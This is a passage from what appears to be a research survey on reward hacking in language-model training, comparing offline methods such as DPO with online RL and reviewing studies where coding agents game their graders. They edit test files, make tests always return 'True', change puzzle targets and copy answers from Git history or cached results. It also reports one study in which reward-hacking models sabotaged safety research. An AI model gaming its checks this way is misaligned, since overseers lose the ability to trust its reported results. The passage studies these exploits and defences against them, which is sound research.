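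Their own offline method, EXPO, gave a Llama-3-8B model a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7% for DPO. The raw win rates were almost equal. DP3O supports their first argument better, because Zhang and colleagues compared it directly with iterative training. It did better than iterative DPO when the labels were noisy, but worse when they were clean.

Tang and colleagues also think offline methods can catch up, but mainly by changing the data. An offline method that periodically receives new responses from its own policy is effectively an online method. Meta's results at $s = 100$ support this for maths.

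### Where coverage theory fits

Coverage theory predicts that RLHF can get more than DPO out of the same pairs, which matches the direction of the main result. Its theorems assume that the reference policy generated the data, which is consistent with the finding that offline training works best on pairs close to the starting policy. The theory also fits the changes in the probability of preferred responses. This probability fell most in Tang and colleagues' offline runs, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in online and semi-online DPO on maths.

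The theory, however, does not account for the order of the data. It treats the shuffled and unshuffled versions of an online run as the same dataset, but they produced very different policies. Song and colleagues also assume that DPO and the reward model have the same average error on the data, whereas in the experiments separate reward models were usually more accurate. That difference in accuracy, which is unrelated to coverage, may explain much of the gap. The comparison also does not capture how iterative training can do far more damage than offline training when both learn from very noisy labels.

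### What win rates cannot show

A win rate averages over responses, so it can miss a rare exploit. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, then starts using an exploit in 1% of its responses and loses all of those comparisons. Its win rate falls to 59.4%, a drop smaller than the standard error of about 1.1 points with Tang and colleagues' 2,048 prompts. At 256 responses per step, the exploit would appear two or three times per batch on average, which can be enough for online training to reinforce it.

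An evaluation can also miss declines in abilities it doesn't test. Meta's online chat training raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 62.8%, but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Researchers often remove known exploits before they measure anything. Tang and colleagues' proxy compared two responses at a time and slightly favored one position, even though they had randomized the order during its training. They found that online training easily exploited this bias, so they scored every pair in both orders and used the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues dropped multiple-choice problems because a policy can earn reward on them by guessing. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the published curves compare online training after repairs with offline training that never needed them. An offline policy doesn't query the proxy, so it couldn't exploit the position bias.

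Even a clear fall in win rate could come from one exploit becoming dominant, a growing bias in the labels, or probability shifting to responses that nobody scored. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to record which responses earned reward and when each kind first appeared, as Lyu and colleagues did for their planted exploits.

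## Exploits that require acting in an environment

A coding agent may need several steps to reach an exploit, and whether the exploit earns reward depends on how the environment responds. Suppose an agent can't fix a bug, so it opens the failing test, changes the expected value and runs the suite again. The agent passes if the grader uses the edited file, but the same commands earn no reward if the grader restores the original tests first.

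*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which reinforce the wrong behavior, from under-constrained environments, which let the agent bypass the task. The editable test file is mostly a flaw in the environment, since "all tests pass" would be a reasonable reward if the agent couldn't edit the tests.

### What a log leaves open

An offline agent learns from a log of past attempts: the actions, what the environment returned, and the final score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, describes this as answering counterfactual queries, or questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the log identifies an action's effect in the cases where the agent took that action, but is consistent with many different environments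 in the other cases.

For a model that only writes an answer, only the score is uncertain. With an agent, the next state is uncertain too.

Suppose a developer has a log of 10,000 attempts at fixing bugs, none of which edits a test file, and runs DPO on whole trajectories, pairing passing attempts with failing ones. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent in much this way, on about 21,000 pairs. An AI evaluator scored several attempts at each task, and the team paired the two best with the two worst.

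Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen before step $t$, $a_t$ its action and $o_{t+1}$ what the environment returns. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$\pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The environment's part, $P$, is the same for the policy and the reference policy, so it cancels in their ratio. The implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

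The environment therefore affects DPO only through the logged histories and their labels. Since no logged attempt edits the tests, a grader that uses edited tests and one that restores the originals would produce the same log. Any offline method, including DPO, would then learn the same policy with either grader, and couldn't learn from this log whether editing the tests raises the reward.

A model trained with DPO can still learn to run the test suite before finishing, read the failing test, and edit source files. Learning some of these actions may make editing a test more likely, because the actions are similar. Extrapolation could also raise the probability of editing a test, as it can for any unseen response. But neither effect would depend on whether the exploit works. The model may also have learned from pretraining how graders usually behave, and DPO doesn't remove that knowledge.

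If even one logged attempt passes by editing the test, a label based on the test result marks that attempt as preferred, and the exploit is now inherited from the logged data.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) instead pairs the expert's action at each point in a trajectory with an action that the student model proposes but never runs. If the student proposed editing the test, training would discourage that action under either grader, but only because the expert didn't do it. Training would also discourage an honest action that was better than the expert's.

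### The chance of sampling several steps

An online agent can try the edit and observe the result, but it must first take the actions that lead to that point. If an exploit needs $k$ particular actions, and the policy takes each with probability $p$ once it has taken the earlier ones, the chance of the whole sequence is $p^k$. The table gives the expected number of complete exploits in 76,800 attempts, the number of samples in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

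| Chance of each step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 768 | 7.7 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 6,912 | 622 | 56 |
| 50% | 19,200 | 4,800 | 1,200 |

If a six-step exploit is scored only at the end, completing five steps earns no credit. But after the first few successes, the exploit can quickly become more common. If training doubles the probability of each step, the whole exploit becomes 64 times as likely.

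The difficulty depends on whether the learner can restart from partway through a sequence. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies a model that follows a hidden path of $H$ tokens. On the path, it chooses the correct next token with probability $p$, and after one wrong token it chooses uniformly. Telling apart two such models that differ only in the last step takes at least $1/(3p^{H-1})$ samples drawn from the start. With ten possible tokens, $p = 0.5$ and $H = 21$, that is about 350,000 samples, even if the learner sees the model's full next-token probabilities along each one. A learner that can return to a partial sequence and extend it by one token needs at most 1,764 samples to recover the whole path with 95% confidence.

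Rege analyzes text generation from a fixed model without tools, but the reasoning about reaching a rare point also applies to agents. By that reasoning, training that restarts from saved intermediate states could make long exploits much easier to find.

Real exploits may also be less rare than their length suggests, because many of their steps are ordinary work for a coding agent, such as listing a directory or opening files. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly completed a five-step exploit in an environment without a sandbox. They listed a directory, noticed cached results from earlier evaluations, opened them, read the expected answer and copied it word for word.

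### Lower bounds for learning from logs

Offline reinforcement learning has a standard example of a sequence that logs miss, the combination lock. At each step the agent presses one of $A$ buttons, and only one sequence leads to the reward. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used it to prove that any offline method needs at least on the order of

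$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\, \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

logged episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps. With ten buttons, six steps and at least seven states, the first factor is a million. A learner that could experiment, and could see whether each press advanced the lock, would need at most 60 tries.

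The result holds even if a nearly optimal policy generated the log. The worst case is more severe if the logging policy strongly favors some actions, because the combination may consist of actions that it rarely takes. Logs are adequate if either the number of states or the number of steps is small, but a coding agent encounters many states and takes many steps.

The bound applies to any rewarded sequence, whether it leads to a better bug fix or to a flaw in the grader. The same limit that keeps an offline agent from finding hidden exploits also keeps it from finding hidden good solutions. Online training doesn't automatically benefit from experimenting, because a policy trained only on final scores gets no signal that its first three button presses were right.

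#### Coverage when the environment is random

The coverage constants discussed so far bound the ratio of a response's probability under a new policy to its probability under the old one. For an agent, this ratio is a product over all its actions, and chance events in the environment can make it much larger. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) analyzes this problem for the KL-penalized objective, using logged data that may come from the reference policy.

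Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and let $H$ be the effective number of steps, so that the average total reward is at most $H$. In a deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps, the optimal policy makes no trajectory more than $e^{H/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. If the environment responds randomly, there may be no such limit.

Liu's example is a chain of states with two actions, "go" and "quit", which the reference policy chooses equally often. Quitting gives no reward. Going leads to the maximum reward half the time and otherwise to the next state. Going is worthwhile at every state, so the optimal policy chooses it more often than the reference policy does. For $\beta = H$ and a long horizon, it goes about 67% of the time instead of 50%. In an unlucky trajectory, the policy keeps going but never reaches the reward, and these increases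 in probability multiply. After 20 states, the trajectory is about 350 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas a deterministic environment would limit the factor to 2.7.

The log still covers the optimal policy to some extent. For any event $E$ along the way, such as reaching a certain state, Liu proves that

$$P_{\text{ref}}(E) \ge e^{-2.75H/\beta}\, P^*(E)^{1+6H/\beta}$$

where $P^*$ is the probability under the optimal policy. If that policy brings about an event 1% of the time and $H/\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy does so at least once in about 2,100 attempts. At $H/\beta = 1$, the guarantee falls to about six times in $10^{16}$. The true loss of coverage may be far milder, since Liu shows that some power of this kind is necessary for $\beta \ge H$, but with a much smaller exponent.

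Even with good coverage, the data needs are large. If the log covers the optimal policy within a factor of $C$, every method needs on the order of

$$\frac{K C H^3}{\varepsilon \max(\varepsilon, \beta)}$$

samples on some problems, where $K$ counts the combinations of state and action. For a coding agent, $K$ is far too large for this to be a practical target.

Liu also confirms a version of Song and colleagues' conjecture that, without pessimism, data covering only the optimal policy is not enough. In the counterexample, a common action succeeds 75% of the time, and each of many rare actions succeeds 50% of the time. The log contains most rare actions about once, if at all. Some of those succeeded by chance, so they look perfect. When $\beta$ is small, a method without pessimism puts at least half its probability on them, while a pessimistic method avoids this given enough data. The example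 involves rewards rather than preferences. In coding, a flaky test that passes once by luck could have the same effect.

Unlike DPO, both of these methods assign the lowest possible value to an action with no data, so neither would select the test edit, which is absent from the logs.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Pessimism can lead an offline agent to perform well even when its rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Many agents still performed well, and on a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, some beat agents trained on the true reward.

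Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the algorithm and the data. A pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the data as bad, so the agent learns to stay within the data over the long run as well as at the next step, which they call a survival instinct. The data also often have a helpful bias. Recording stops when the robot falls, so the long trajectories are the ones in which it hopped well, and the agent has to keep hopping to stay within the data.

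The effect disappears without that bias. In the running task halfcheetah, where all recordings have the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The effect was also weaker on datasets that mix many policies, because there are many ways to stay within the data and the agent needs the reward to choose among them.

For a coding agent, this suggests that training on a log of honest attempts could keep a sufficiently pessimistic learner from editing tests, even if the grader would accept the edits. More varied logs would weaken this protection, particularly if some attempts already contain exploits. The result gives no reason to expect the same protection from plain DPO, which lacks the pessimism. The experiments are small simulations from 2023, but they do show that a wrong reward that is harmless offline can be disastrous online, where the agent can seek out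 the states that the reward overrates.

### Exploits in agent training

Developers have documented many exploits by agents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 exploited its evaluation in 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, and Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the expected test values directly or modified the test files.

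The 2026 accounts include exploits that occurred during training, most commonly finding a published answer. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents retrieved bug fixes from a project's Git history, which stores past and sometimes future versions of the code. In one training environment, the model copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder. The team removed the leaked material. It also restored the protected test files before grading, which blocks the test-editing exploit.

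Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar behavior in bug-fixing tasks. One agent installed a newer release of the package it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. Others downloaded the current source code or looked up the original discussion of the bug. Before the final run, the team had a separate "hack agent" attack the environments. It found many exploits that the team had not seen in training, and it found more after each round of repairs until it could no longer find one that worked. Training had therefore reached only some of the exploits that a deliberate search could find.

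During the final run, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of trajectories, and a grader set the reward for those trajectories to zero. Each batch had about 25,000 trajectories, so 2% would still be about 500 per batch, not counting undetected exploits.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models were told to look for exploits in 1,860 terminal tasks and found them in 409, or 22%. This measures how many tasks are vulnerable, but not how often agents would exploit them without being told to look.

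Reinforcement learning seems to make models more likely to use such exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and calls them suggestive evidence from one model family. Hardening the environments cut exploit rates by 88% without lowering the share of correct solutions.

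Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether coding models still look for existing answers when there are none to find. He gave them 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with the network blocked and all later commits deleted. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the visible history, then Git's raw storage, then the rest of the disk. In Gui's view, the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

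That is plausible, given what *Maco-RL* and *MiMo-V2.6* describe, but his experiment didn't train any models and can't distinguish a learned habit from an improvised search. His most severe category also includes listing installed packages and system headers, which an engineer might do for honest reasons.

Exploits often come late in an attempt. *BenchShield* (2026) found exploits in 314 of the 456 trajectories it examined, typically after legitimate work. A developer who checks only the starting environment or the final answer can easily miss them, including when filtering a log for offline training.

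### Finding an exploit after training

An agent cannot discover an exploit during offline training. Once trained, it may still recognize a new exploit that resembles tricks in its data, or find one by trial and error after deployment.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first possibility in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small models on examples of several coding shortcuts, then tested them on new coding tasks. Qwen3-4B passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones on 69% of the tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 88%. Some of these failures may have been ordinary bugs, and the models learned by imitation rather than DPO. Still, the models clearly used shortcuts on tasks outside their training examples.

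Roth and colleagues measured the discovery of exploits by trial, without updating the models' weights. They gave models text games and a simulated file system containing planted exploits, so that a program could detect each use. In one experiment, a model played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier ones. A hidden file held the secret word. Each of three models played 20 of these series.

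The models often needed several games, including some losses, before they first read the file. After that, they read it in almost every game. Roth and colleagues call this addictive. A simpler explanation is that a model with the file's location in memory no longer has to search for it. Two other models never read the file in this setup.

Exploits were rarer when they were harder to reach, as the calculation with $p^k$ would suggest. The exploitation rate fell at each level as the researchers buried the file deeper among decoys and finally encrypted it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5 always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never did otherwise. Making the games harder, however, usually made exploitation more common. Forbidding exploits in the prompt reduced them but didn't stop them.

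The prompts included a note that the models had file access, so reading a file may be curiosity rather than cheating. Results also depended heavily on the type of exploit. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution in the main benchmark but used planted bugs in 28% of its runs on games that had them. A model's avoidance of one exploit is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid others.

*COBALT* (2026) found a related problem in a setting closer to offline training. It trained a coding model on logged trajectories, then gave models incorrect test cases as feedback. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy these tests. Adding such cases to the training data only partly fixed the problem.

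### KL penalties as a brake

The reverse KL penalty is one defense in online training that works without anyone knowing the exploit in advance. Online training computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, so it penalizes a new exploit as soon as the exploit starts to become more common in them.

The KL penalty may not prevent these exploits reliably, because with a small $\beta$, even an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy can dominate the optimal policy. The penalty also starts at zero and grows only as the exploit becomes more frequent, so it slows the exploit's spread more than it prevents it.

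Zhao and colleagues tested this on LeetCode programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted any program that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared ordinary training with three alternatives, including adding the usual KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting trains the model with a system prompt that asks for exploits, in the hope that it won't use them when the prompt is removed.

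The third is their own persona-preserving penalty. It rests on the idea that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays without instructions, which influences its behavior under every other prompt. The policy earns reward under a "programmer" system prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$, but the penalty applies to its answers without a system prompt, $s_\emptyset$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{tr}}) + w\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

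The policy can therefore change under the training prompt, as long as its default behavior stays the same. The weight $w$ was also 0.05. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets for accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Exploit rate, training prompt | Exploit rate, prompt forbidding exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% (6.3) | 49.8% | 53.6% |
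| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% (1.8) | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% (3.7) | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% (3.8) | 0.2% | 0% |

Both penalties stopped the exploit, but the ordinary one removed most of the accuracy gain. The persona-preserving penalty kept most of that gain on average, though accuracy varied enough between runs that the size of this advantage is uncertain.

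A penalty on one prompt also prevents exploits under another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the exploit rarer everywhere, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to sample and reward it. Their fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. When the training data demonstrated exploits, the same kind of penalty reduced the exploit rate under other prompts, from 70% to 11% for Qwen3-4B, but the rate remained at 74% under the training prompt. The penalty seems to work much better against exploits that the policy must discover than against those demonstrated in its training data.

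The evidence comes from one small model and one exploit that fits in a single response. Long exploits made of ordinary actions could be harder to stop. If the reference policy already takes each of six steps half the time, a policy that always completes the exploit has a KL divergence of only 4.2 nats from it. With a KL weight of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.2 points, much less than the 1 point an agent could gain by using the exploit to pass a task it can't solve.

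## Exploits learned offline and amplified online

Most developers train a model on fixed data before they train it online. If the fixed data contain an exploit, the policy may already produce it when online training begins, and the scorer can reward it from the first step.

Lyu and colleagues deliberately introduced such exploits into their policies. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a training pipeline can also introduce them accidentally.

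### Countdown-Code

Countdown-Code is based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, into a target, such as 57, using each number exactly once. The model receives the puzzle as two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and the other contains a test that checks the arithmetic and the use of the numbers. The model returns both files, so it can edit either one.

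The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, and it is not used in training. A response counts as a reward exploit if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This happens if the model rewrites the test to accept anything, or replaces the puzzle with one it can solve. Checking arithmetic takes little compute and is exact, so the researchers can measure exploitation without an AI judge.

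The model is prompted to return edited versions of both files and told that only a passing test earns reward. It isn't told to leave the test unchanged, so some exploits may come from reading the instructions literally.

### Why filtering by test result keeps the cheating

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned its models on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test, a common way to clean synthetic data. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, used a cheat. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer, for example by making the test always return "True".

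A filter of this kind raises the share of cheating in the data, because it removes honest failures but keeps cases where the model passed by editing the test. The effect was tiny here because o4-mini solved nearly every puzzle, but it could be large on harder tasks. If a teacher model honestly solves half of its tasks, cheats on 5% and honestly fails the rest, filtering by test result raises the share of cheating from 5% to 9%.

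Khalifa and colleagues removed the problem in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by checking the answers against the original puzzles before running the same reinforcement learning. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other treatment they tried. This comparison also shows that the cheating examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the later exploitation. The check requires a reliable measure of the true reward, but developers need to run it only once, on a fixed dataset.

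### Reinforcement learning with and without the cheating examples

The team first trained eight Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GRPO, without fine-tuning them on o4-mini's solutions beforehand. Two of the eight, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, came to rely on exploits. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they had access to the same loophole.

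The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on the 15,599 solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models started with exploit rates close to zero, but several were exploiting the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training and solved fewer puzzles as their exploit rates rose. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly exploited the test.

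Nobody knows why some models resisted, though Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in size and earlier training. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they updated all the weights of the smaller models but trained only small adapters on the larger ones.

A model fine-tuned on data containing 1.2% exploits can produce exploits at a higher rate than that. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B and found exploits in 4.7% of the model's responses before any reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that o4-mini cheated when it was stuck, and a weaker model gets stuck more often. With 32 puzzles per step and eight responses to each, as in Khalifa and colleagues' runs, a 4.7% rate would mean about 12 exploits in the first step. Nearly all would earn reward, because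 the model supplies its own test. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation below 1.92 per step, and this is well above that level.

The starting rate matters, but Deng and colleagues found that it did not determine when exploitation became dominant. They also used their simulator to estimate how much a rewarded exploit on one problem encourages exploits on others. Their example for the highest-ranked problem is a program that returns stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. An always-true test should spread even more easily, since the same edit works on every Countdown puzzle.

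### How much contamination it takes

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant models had been trained on too few cheating examples. They built smaller datasets of 2,000 solutions with 5%, 10% or 20% cheating, fine-tuned three models on each, and then trained them with GRPO. The table shows roughly where each exploit rate levelled off.

| Model | 5% cheating | 10% and 20% cheating |
|---|---|---|
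| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Exploitation began later in the 5% runs for all three models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheating changed only how soon it began.

The team concludes that the share of cheating examples matters, rather than the size of the dataset. They contrast this with earlier work on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size. But the dataset size was fixed at 2,000 in this test, so the number of cheating examples rose with their share, from 100 to 200 to 400, and the test can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share.

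A comparison with the earlier runs is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B's exploitation rate stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached about 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The smaller dataset had fewer cheating examples and fewer honest ones, yet led to more exploitation. This supports the team's conclusion, at least for that model.

Honest examples may also protect a model that would otherwise find an exploit by itself. Qwen2.5-3B exploited the reward in about 60% of responses after reinforcement learning alone, but in only 19% when it had first trained on the 5% dataset. The experiment did not include a run with 2,000 honest solutions, which would have tested this directly.

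### The data can determine the form of the exploit

Khalifa and colleagues compared the exploits of two models, one fine-tuned on the contaminated data and one trained only by reinforcement learning. The percentage for each type is its share of the exploits, measured when the model always output its most likely next token.

| Model and training | Exploit rate | Changed the test | Changed the target |
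|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, contaminated fine-tuning, then GRPO | 96.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO only | 60.7% | 0% | 100% |

For the puzzle with the target 57, the fine-tuned model rewrote the test to return "True" and left its answer empty, repeating a trick from its training data. The other model tried several sums, reached 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, and changed the target to 175. It seems to have arrived at its exploit while trying to solve the puzzle.

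This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in size as well as training and there is only one of each, but it fits the exposure account. Fine-tuning made one exploit much more common than the alternatives, and once that exploit earns full reward on almost every puzzle, switching to another can add little reward.

The tendency to exploit tests also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. Most of these exploits hard-coded the expected outputs, a trick that Countdown-Code doesn't teach. An AI judge identified the exploits,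 and its agreement with human labels was good but not perfect.

Model families differ in how much training on some exploits leads them to use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of coding exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

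### Penalties and the exploits left over

A developer who can't clean the data can penalize exploits during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each exploit, leaving it positive. If every honest attempt in a group fails, this penalty has almost no effect under GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a score of 0.25 among zeros gives the same advantage as a score of 1 among zeros. The penalty changes the direction of the update only when an honest attempt succeeds and outscores the exploit. That was apparently enough, since exploitation fell below 20% and the model kept improving at the puzzles.

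These penalties covered every kind of exploit, but a real detector may miss some. Ward and colleagues tested this case with their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and a detector that detected only tests rewritten to pass trivially. Without a penalty, the model used this exploit in most of its responses. With the penalty, it stopped using it and the detector reported no exploits, but in about 26% of responses the model instead removed the rule about using each number once.

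Both exploits were already present after fine-tuning, the trivial test at 2.0% and the missing rule at 1.6%. The contaminated data had therefore given the policy a second exploit to fall back on. Similarly, in Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking one planted family of exploits led to another.

Ward and colleagues' alternative is gradient routing, which controls where in the network a behavior is learned. They add two sets of new weights to the model, a "retain" set and a "forget" set:

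1. If the detector flags a response, the update changes only the forget weights.
2. If the detector doesn't flag it, the update changes both sets.
3. After training, the developer deletes the forget weights.

The reward stays the same, so the policy gains nothing by switching to an exploit that the detector misses. During training, the full model rewrote the test in up to 38% of its responses. After the team deleted the forget weights, the rate of all exploits combined fell to 1.6%, and the model's puzzle solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. When both sets of weights learned from every response, deleting the forget weights still left an exploit rate of about 22%, so most of the reduction came from the routing.

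The likely reason is that the detectable exploit crowded out the others. While the full model could get its reward by rewriting the test, removing the rule would have added little reward. This crowding out would not work where the policy samples both exploits throughout training, although routing also helped in some such toy environments.

#### Agent trajectories that contain exploits

The same team tried gradient routing on multi-step data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of frontier models doing terminal tasks, in which the model types commands and reads the output. An AI judge found an exploit in half of these trajectories. To imitate a detector that catches only some exploits, the team labeled a random fifth of the exploit trajectories, or 10% of the data. Deleting the labeled trajectories would barely help, because about 44% of the rest would still contain exploits.

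They tested the models on 99 new tasks with flawed graders. When the prompt told the model to look for exploits, the results differed sharply:

| Training | Approximate exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| All exploit trajectories removed | 30% |
| Same added weights, no routing | 80% |
| Gradient routing | 0% |

With routing, the model also solved tasks correctly at the same rate as when the team removed every exploit trajectory. Zero exploits in 99 tasks is still consistent with a true exploit rate of up to about 3%.

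When models were not asked for exploits, the differences were much smaller. Most methods had exploit rates below about 5%, including the version without routing, which also solved more tasks correctly than the routed model. Each method had only one training run. The experiment stopped after fine-tuning, so it measures how prone a model would be to exploits at the start of online training, but not how online training would change that. A real detector would probably miss particular kinds of exploit rather than a random four fifths of them, which could make routing less effective.

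### Telling models about exploits before training

Exploits can also become reachable without fine-tuning on demonstrations. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a study of reward hacking in the company's own training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, and they describe the original design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

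Anthropic gave its models information about the exploits before or during reinforcement learning, either by describing them in the system prompt or by first training the models on synthetic documents that discussed them, such as invented news articles and research papers. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks with those loopholes then taught the models to use them. One exploit ended the program with a success code before any test had run, and another made every comparison return "True".

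The models that learned to exploit the tasks also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging safety research. The study is therefore important evidence about what reward hacking can lead to, but weaker evidence about how often online training finds an exploit unaided, because the models already had information about what to look for.

Golechha and colleagues' results show that a model can learn about an exploit without often using it. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on coding tasks with no hints, the trained models used the exploits very rarely, and the original models never did.

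During reinforcement learning without hints, that small change was enough for both Olmo models to learn to exploit the tasks in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The team had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more responses to each prompt. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned them. The control runs had the loopholes closed, so they don't measure how often a model without the documents would have found the exploits.

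In another set of runs, the models got only the descriptions in the prompt and an instruction not to use the exploits. All four still learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tested, which went up to 0.02. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty of 0.05 had stopped an exploit that the policy had to find for itself. The studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the penalty keeps an exploit too rare to be sampled.

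Training on documents can also speed up exploitation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The resulting model learned to exploit coding tasks faster and more reliably than the original, and did so in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps. The tests in these tasks were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution normally couldn't pass, which left few alternatives to exploits. However, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss exploits without demonstrating them can make a model either more or less likely to use them.

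Prior exposure is not always necessary either. In June 2026, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reported that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B reliably learned to exploit a varied set of coding environments, and that the behavior carried over to environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS-120B was among the models that had failed to learn from documents in Golechha and colleagues' runs, so the choice of environments can evidently matter as much as what the model has read. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code found no exploit, but they were far smaller than these two, so that result may be weak evidence about current models.

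### Does conservative DPO make later exploitation worse?

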